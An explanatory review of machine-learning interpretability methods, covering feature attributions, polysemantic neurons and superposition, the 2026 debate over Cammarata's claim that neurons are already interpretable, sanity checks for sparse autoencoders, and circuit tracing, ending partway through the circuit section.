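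Bilodeau and colleagues likewise advise users to define their task before looking for a method that addresses it directly. They describe a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. A direct test would drop the rule and recalculate the result. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but not as a full explanation of what happens inside a network. However, a low score is a poor reason to stop investigating an input, because an input with zero attribution can still affect the output.

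### Whether attributions help people

Recent evidence on whether attributions help users is mixed. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether attributions make a language model easier to predict. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. A predictor saw the model's answer to one question and guessed its answer to another about the same passage. Naming the sentence with the highest attribution score increased exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the highest-scoring word made almost no difference. The model's own step-by-step reasoning helped more, increasing exact matches by 18 to 24 points.

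The predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini, so the experiment shows that sentence scores contain useful information but not that people can use it. The three models it had to predict date from 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to use heatmaps on line graphs to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. The researchers had designed the AI's rule, so they could control how much of the heatmap overlapped the region that determined the answer. Participants did worse at 70% or 55% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had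 used. A faithful attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that people understand a system, even one far simpler than a language model.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This weakens the evidence from studies that rely on ratings, including two from 2025 whose findings don't show that people made better decisions. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, participants generally rated Shapley-based scores for code-writing models as useful. In a small study of *CafGa*, a tool that lets users choose which words to score together, participants rated explanations with human-made groupings as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons.

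Explanations can also make decisions worse. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) cites studies in which attributions helped people find bias and errors, and several in which people abandoned correct answers after seeing a persuasive but misleading explanation. Attributions are therefore safer when an engineer can test what they suggest than when a user treats them as a reason to trust an answer.

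## Why a single neuron is hard to interpret

Feature attributions connect a network's output to its input but reveal little about the computation in between. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain that computation, and individual neurons are the obvious place to start. If every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers could label them all and read a network's activations as a list of what it had detected in the input.

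Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, respond to curves, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). But a neuron in a later layer, which researchers label 4e:55, responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a neuron with no sensible meaning. In October 2026, one of the people who had made it famous argued that the field had misread it.

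### Polysemanticity and superposition

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run many inputs through the network and collect those that activate the neuron most. The neuron is monosemantic if these inputs share one obvious feature, and polysemantic if they seem unrelated. In one small language model, for example, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity is still widespread in large language models, according to *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

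A polysemantic neuron's activation alone doesn't show which feature the network has detected. Neuron 4e:55, for example, can fire for a cat or a car, so an engineer who switched it off to stop the network recognising cats might also damage its recognition of cars.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, a hypothesis about its cause. The hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is an internally represented property, such as "contains a dog's snout".

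To see what a direction is, take a layer with two neurons. Its two activations are the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet, and each feature moves the point a certain way when it is present. With more neurons the sheet becomes a space with more dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Elhage and colleagues write the activations h as a sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and Wᵢ is its direction. Each neuron is one axis of the space. If a feature's direction lies exactly along an axis, and no other feature affects that axis, the neuron is monosemantic.

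Polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Suppose two neurons represent "cat" with the direction (1, 1) and "car" with (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but the network can still separate them perfectly because the directions are at right angles. Superposition can occur outside neurons, in any list of numbers that represents more features than it has entries, including a transformer's residual stream.

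A neuron may also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes someone who has never heard of entropy studying an entropy detector. The reading rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the observer concludes that the detector responds to two unrelated things. Poor tools can mislead in a similar way, and flaws in a network's design or training could leave some neurons with no coherent function.

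### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to find out whether superposition can happen. Each network received a list x of invented features, squeezed it into a shorter list h, and tried to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The researchers controlled how often each feature was active and how heavily the loss penalised errors on it. When the network had only two numbers in which to store five features, and the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and ignored the other three. When features were rarely active, it stored more of them than it had numbers.

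All five features, labelled A to E in order around the circle, fit if their arrows have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The network computes a reading for each feature, which is how far the point h lies along that feature's arrow. When only A is active, and fully so, the reading for any other feature is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and A's. That is about 0.31 for A's neighbours, B and E, and −0.81 for C and D.

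| Active | Reading on A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The readings of 0.31 are interference, since B and E are absent. To remove them, the bias b subtracts 0.31 from every reading, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. Only A's reading stays above zero, at 0.69. ReLU, the non-linear function, matters because it helps remove interference. When Elhage and colleagues left out ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had numbers.

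When two neighbouring features, such as A and B, are present together, both read too high, but the network still identifies them correctly. When two features that are not neighbours, such as A and C, are present together, each reads only 0.19, so the threshold removes both. B, which lies between them, reads 0.62 and appears to be present when it isn't. Changing the threshold would not help, because the arrows for A and C add up to 0.62 times the arrow for B. The network therefore cannot distinguish A and C together from a fairly weak B.

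Five of the ten possible pairs fail like this, so the scheme works only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is fully active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Only about 2% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, and the network misreads roughly half of those. Storing only two features would cause far more errors, because the network would miss the other three every time they occurred. If each feature were active in half of all inputs, 84% of the inputs with any feature would contain more than one, and the readings would be wrong much of the time.

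The pentagon also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two numbers are neurons and A lies along the first axis, the first neuron's activation is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. It responds to all five features even though they are unrelated.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, with far less interference than in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues got similar results with 80 features in 20 numbers, and showed that a network can do simple calculations on features in superposition. But they had invented the features, so they knew the right answer. They wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

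Some evidence from real language models has appeared since. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes a 2025 study in which Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models represent tens of thousands of tokens in only a few thousand dimensions. Every token had its own direction, and the overlap between directions shrank in proportion to the model's width, as the theory of superposition predicted. This is good evidence that language models use superposition somewhere, but it concerns the directions of tokens and doesn't establish that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts.

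Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong thing to study and turned to sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that express a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to InceptionV1's early layers, found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

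### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented neuron 4e:55 as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He rejected this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that people can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis.

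He now thinks 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it is also excited by other things, such as a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and inhibited by round shapes. By contrast, AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* had said that, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no feature that would explain the response.

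The pool table and the train are better evidence than the cat and the car, because it is easy to find something in common between two pictures after seeing them. Someone who thought of 4e:55 as a cat-and-car neuron would not have expected the pool table or the train. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. This is a more modest claim than calling it simply a V detector, because the label "V shape" may not be enough to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to a particular V.

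Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and then comes to respond to related things during training. Hyperdimensional describes a neuron that fired first on the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined a spelling pattern with an unrelated phrase. In recursive generalization, things share a neuron because each is connected to an earlier one, rather than because they rarely occur together, as in superposition.

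Other apparent mixtures disappear on closer inspection. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. He also proposes describing neurons by what they let through to the rest of the network and what they block. On this view, a neuron may have a simple role that no single noun describes.

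Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 comes from changing the network's architecture. Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata says that with the kind of architectural improvements that later became standard, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, it should have stayed that way, because the network had the same number of neurons and the same data to learn. This result is much weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent a far wider range of concepts.

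Cammarata also reports that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. This doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because superposition also predicts cleaner neurons in larger models. A network with more neurons can represent more features without sharing neurons between them. One definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues consider even refers to the neurons of a sufficiently large model.

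### What the new percentages count

The most widely repeated figures are for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project Cammarata led at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of them, or about 5,200. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sample is large enough to give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

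The two figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short description of a neuron and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from it. A neuron counted as interpreted if the predictions matched the real activations well enough, and according to Head Topics, the 1.7% figure comes from the project's most generous measure. A neuron with a clear meaning could fail this test because GPT-4 described it badly or made poor predictions, whereas a neuron can pass the new test by having one main meaning, even if it also does other things that a short description would miss.

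For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Neurons in models like Qwen3 have two important ends because they multiply two weighted sums of the incoming numbers h:

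activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor works roughly like a gate that is open or nearly shut. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can affect later layers in two opposite ways. GPT-2's neurons use a function that barely goes below zero, so only their positive outputs matter.

Neurons look simpler when their positive and negative poles are counted separately. If a neuron's positive pole responded to legal language and its negative pole to recipes, each pole would have one main function, but many people would call the neuron polysemantic. We therefore can't conclude that 90% of Qwen3-32B's neurons have a single meaning.

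Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the same general point that nobody has shown a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%. The model, the unit, the tools and the standard for success all changed between the two figures. To measure progress in the tools alone, researchers would have to rerun the 2023 test on the same GPT-2 neurons, using descriptions from today's models. The newer figures still suggest that a large majority of neurons have a recognisable main role, which few researchers believed in 2023.

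### Nanda's objections and the companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

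In the essay, Cammarata accepts that a neuron may have two or three meanings but thinks people should treat them as one group, because the network put them together for a reason. He adds that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. Some of this disagreement is about words, since "diy" and "do it yourself" could count as one meaning or two. But with a loose enough definition of "related", almost any mixture of meanings would count as one group. A better test is whether someone who has read a description of the neuron can predict what it will do on new inputs.

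The technical companion paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It puts less weight on whether a neuron has one meaning and more on the computations the neuron takes part in. It groups the occasions on which a neuron fires into "modes", according to what caused it to fire and what it then did. According to the summary by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, most neurons have only one mode, and AI-written descriptions can predict how neurons behave. Having one mode is a more demanding standard than the essay's "one main job", and it partly answers the complaint about loose definitions.

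In the paper's experiments on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their blocks for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Someone explaining an output could therefore focus on a small share of the neurons. But the loss is averaged over a lot of text, so a 2.9% rise could mean slight damage everywhere or serious damage to a few unusual tasks.

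Nanda's worry about completeness is harder to answer. According to the Hindustan Times, he is concerned that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they have the full picture. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. An engineer tracing an ordinary error about Colorado could safely ignore the tornado mode, but someone trying to rule out a harmful behaviour would have to account for such rare modes, because the behaviour might depend on one. testingthewaters recalls that interpretability research began partly as a way to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where descriptions that work on typical text may be least reliable.

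Nanda also argues that researchers have to explain how neurons combine into mechanisms, which a complete list of labels wouldn't do. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because understanding one neuron limits the possible explanations of the neurons connected to it, much as answers do in a crossword. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs highly speculative. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the approach would work on their unpublished architectures.

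Other researchers are less impressed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. This could be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main function, because knowing that a neuron responds to V shapes doesn't explain how the network combines that response with thousands of others to classify a picture as a cat.

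## Sparse autoencoders and the comparison with random ones

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because of polysemantic neurons. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the model stores its features in superposition, each direction in the dictionary should ideally match one feature.

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against it and have mostly relied on indirect evidence. In 2025 and 2026, several studies found that SAEs with random parts, and SAEs trained on random networks, produce much of the same evidence.

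### Encoder, dictionary and penalty

Researchers first record a model's activations at one point, such as the residual stream halfway up, while the model reads a very large amount of text. Let x be one of these lists of numbers. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates a strength zᵢ for every entry in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

W is a table of weights and c a list of biases, and ReLU switches off any entry whose sum is negative. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results:

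x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x has numbers. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the SAE, to minimise

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active entries, and the constant λ sets its weight.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows how the penalty can favour either the right or the wrong answer. Suppose the dictionary already contains the five correct arrows. If only feature A is present, the SAE can reproduce the point perfectly with A at strength 1, or with A's neighbours B and E at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for A alone and 3.24λ for the neighbours, so training favours A, which is correct. If A and C are both present at strength 1, their sum lies exactly on B's arrow, and the SAE can reproduce it with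 B alone at strength 0.62. The penalty is then 0.62λ for B and 2λ for A and C, so training favours B even though B is absent.

The penalty also shrinks the strengths, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when A has a strength of 0.95 instead of 1. Newer designs limit the active entries in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input, BatchTopK keeps a fixed total across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

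### Labels, steering and Anthropic's early results

Researchers label an entry much as they label a neuron. They look at the passages that activate it most strongly, describe what those passages have in common, and check whether the description predicts the entry's activity in new text.

To steer a model, they change one entry's strength from zᵢ to some chosen value t and let the model continue from the altered activations:

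x′ = x + (t − zᵢ)dᵢ

Everything else in x stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Two Anthropic studies of long-outdated models made the method popular. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of the researchers scored neurons and SAE entries for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer couldn't even guess what it represented. The median SAE entry scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

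One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry. No single neuron responded in the same way. When the researchers held the entry at its maximum strength, the model generated text that fitted the label. They also found a very similar entry in a second transformer trained from different random weights.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although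 the SAE had trained only on text. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, turning this entry up made the model's replies focus on the bridge. Anthropic later described such experiments as qualitative in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024).

These results encouraged researchers to infer that if an SAE reconstructs activations well from a few entries with readable labels, it has found the features the model uses. Researchers can test this inference by looking for the same evidence where they already know the features, or know that the SAE can't have learned them properly.

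### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 invented features. Each feature was a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. The researchers gave four leading SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries, which nobody knows for a real model. They measured reconstruction as

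explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

and then checked how many of the invented features had an entry pointing in nearly the same direction.

| Design | Recovered when all features were equally common | Recovered when some were much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the features were equally common, the three weaker designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of them. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features could be found.

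The test with unequal frequencies is more realistic. The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to rule out a rare harmful behaviour.

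TopK's success may also depend on keeping the correct number of entries. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment in which its recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when researchers raised that number from 20 to 50.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from 2024, and compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions.

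1. In the frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to use each one and how strongly.
2. In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights are random, so chance largely determines what activates each entry. The SAE learns the thresholds and the directions.
3. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

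The researchers applied four tests, including explained variance, probing accuracy and causal editing. Probing accuracy measures how often the single entry that best detects a concept, such as a positive review, is right (guessing gives 0.5). Causal editing copies entries' strengths from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended change happens and how often other facts stay the same.

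These are the results for BatchTopK in a middle layer:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fourth test measured interpretability. GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen entries from each SAE, then used each description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the entry. Accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the best partly random SAE. The descriptions for the partly random SAE included sensible concepts such as future events and deadlines.

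Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But their headline numbers compare the trained SAE with whichever partly random version did best on each test, and no single version matched it on all four tests. Across the layers and models they tried, trained SAEs always reconstructed activations significantly better than the partly random versions, and did significantly better in about two-thirds of the probing and editing comparisons.

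The editing scores also need careful reading, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 by leaving all the other facts intact. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to failure. In a later layer of Gemma, and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The partly random versions scored nearly as high there, mainly because none of the versions worked well.

The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on editing and matched the trained SAE's labels most closely, is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so this SAE can learn a great deal. But its entries must still point at least about 45 degrees away from almost any feature.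 Good labels and successful edits therefore don't show that an SAE has found a feature's direction accurately.

TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations. Its partly random versions remained competitive with the fully trained one, as they did for the other designs.

### Whether the tests can tell good SAEs from bad ones

The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench metrics by rerunning them on the same SAE, tracking scores as SAEs trained, and comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

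Two metrics failed badly. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example from data in which all the doctors are men. The tester deletes the SAE entries most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the metric's standard setting, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. When the tester deleted 500 entries, better SAEs tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64).

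Targeted probe perturbation deletes the SAE entries that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether other classes are affected. Its standard score was unrelated to how closely an SAE matched the true features. With 500 deletions, scores on both metrics fell over the course of training for SAEs on Gemma, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Probing did better, and its scores generally rose with the true quality of the SAE. The most reliable version uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5. But probing scores can saturate. When the probe could use 16 entries, nearly all trained SAEs scored above 0.99 at detecting single known features, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

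The test is also noisy. Chanin found that in the original version with one entry, two scores from single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the trained SAE beat the frozen decoder by 0.03 on this kind of test, but the difference was not statistically significant even over three runs. The two SAEs may be equally good, or the test may be too noisy to separate them.

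Chanin could not check the label and editing scores against the truth, because invented features have no meaning in language. Partly random SAEs came closest to trained ones on these same two metrics.

### Readable labels from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs but randomised the language model, much as earlier researchers had randomised image classifiers to test saliency maps. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of the SAE's entries predicted the entries' activity about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

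A further control helps explain why. When the researchers replaced the numbers representing each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell to about chance. A random network normally scrambles the word "file" in a consistent way, which preserves information about which word was the input. An SAE can therefore find an entry for "file" even though the network has learned nothing.

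Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the label scores didn't reflect. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while entries in random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at any depth. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model in 2023, they similarly found many entries for single tokens but couldn't make sense of most of the others. Readable labels are therefore weak evidence of learned computation unless they describe something more abstract than particular words.

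### Different runs find different dictionaries

If a model had one correct list of features and SAEs reliably found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Chanin cites a study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random starting weights shared only about 30% of their features.

The disagreement may be less serious than it looks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes later work suggesting that the unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction and fall within the same small regions of activation space from run to run. Each region may then be a real part of the model's representation, even if different runs represent it with different directions. But a researcher who gives a single entry a name and a meaning is partly interpreting a chance result of training.

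Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of entries closely matched a reference entry at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million, although reconstruction was already near the reference level. One entry in a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens was labelled as medical topics, but its best match in the reference was an entry for mathematical expressions and code. Reconstruction therefore doesn't reliably show whether another run would find the same features.

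### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority. According to Chanin, the results came from a safety-relevant detection task and were similar to those of two other studies from that year. In one, classifiers that used SAE entries did worse than plain logistic regression on the original activations, including when data was scarce or labels were wrong. In the other, steering with SAEs worked less well than writing a better prompt or using a simple method that finds a direction by subtracting the average activations without a property from the average with it.

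Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result in a newer comparison. On a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, the subtraction method scored 84.5 with the original activations and 42.3 with SAE entries. They caution that the two versions edited different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

These failures are mainly evidence about how useful SAEs are. A classifier trained on labelled examples of one property has an advantage over a dictionary built without knowing which properties people would look for, even if every entry in the dictionary is correct. But the failures also undermine a practical argument for SAEs, because someone who compared SAEs only with weak alternatives could easily overrate them.

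### Unreal features or inadequate tests

The random controls show that average scores for reconstruction, labels, probing and editing can't establish whether the features SAEs find are real, but they don't show that the features are not real. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves. The entry for Arabic script has better evidence than a good average, because it was selective, changed the output as expected and reappeared in a separately trained model.

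Some of the other evidence does count against the features. The synthetic tests show that an SAE can miss most of what is there, and the disagreement between seeds suggests that many entries are not the only natural units of a model's activations. We can't tell from either result whether a particular entry is genuine. Most of these experiments used fairly small models, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the strongest current systems.

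In an October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues give a conditional defence of SAEs, separating four claims: that an SAE recovers the true features, that its labels are accurate, that the model uses those features in its own computation, and that the SAE helps with some task. An entry might predict whether a review is positive, or let someone change the tone of the output, even if the model doesn't normally use it to judge tone. Many apparent contradictions between studies also come from different goals. For example, removing information about language from a model's representations can improve search across languages, while strengthening it can control the language of an answer.

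They recommend starting with simpler methods when the target is known, using a well-tuned classifier to detect a property or a direction taken straight from the activations for steering. They find SAEs more compelling when researchers don't yet know what to look for, or want one vocabulary for many questions. The negative results mostly concern known targets and leave these other uses largely untested.

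In exploratory work, an entry's label can serve as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds an entry that seems to track deception can write new deceptive statements, along with honest ones on the same subjects, and check whether the entry's activation still differs between the two. She can then train an ordinary classifier on those examples and no longer depend on the SAE. Failing to find such an entry would be much weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, since SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features.

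## Circuits, and whether a mechanism has only one explanation

To explain how neurons or dictionary entries work together, researchers look for circuits. They picture the network as a graph whose nodes can be neurons, attention heads or the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a small part of that graph that they think carries out a particular behaviour.

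### How researchers find and test a circuit

Researchers start with a narrow task and many prompts that call for it. In one standard task, the model must finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They then change activations inside the model while it runs and see how the answer changes. Ablation fixes a part's activation at a constant, usually zero or its average. Patching replaces the activation with the one the same part had on another prompt. If researchers patch one attention head with its activation from a prompt where Mary gives the drink, and the answer switches to "John", that head probably carries information about who the giver is.

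A search program can repeat this for every part and keep only those that matter. The resulting circuit C should then pass two tests. It is sufficient if the model gives nearly the same answers when everything outside C stays frozen at fixed values α:

f(x, with everything outside C fixed at α) ≈ f(x)

It is necessary if the behaviour breaks down when researchers ablate C and let everything else run normally.

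Both tests depend on the replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, note the criticism that zero is arbitrary, because a part may never output zero in normal use. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons' activations to zero and replacing them with activations from other inputs led to completely opposite conclusions about the same neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) discusses the "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate for one that researchers have removed. A part can therefore contribute to the model's output even though deleting it changes nothing.

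### Anthropic's circuit tracing

In 2022, researchers published a circuit for the Mary-and-John task that contained more than two dozen whole attention heads and left the MLPs unexplained, according to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. To get finer detail in a much larger model, Anthropic's researchers built an approximate copy of it from parts that are easier to read, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*.

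They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts what an MLP will output from what goes into it, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. The features at layer k have activations

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

where xₖ is the residual stream and Eₖ a table of weights. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and every later one:

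MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + … + Dₗaₗ

The D's are more tables of weights, one set for each output layer. Training also penalizes active features, so only about a hundred are active on each token.

The result is a replacement model. The largest replacement for a small 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, and copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may not compute it in the same way, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

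From this copy they compute an attribution graph for one prompt. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

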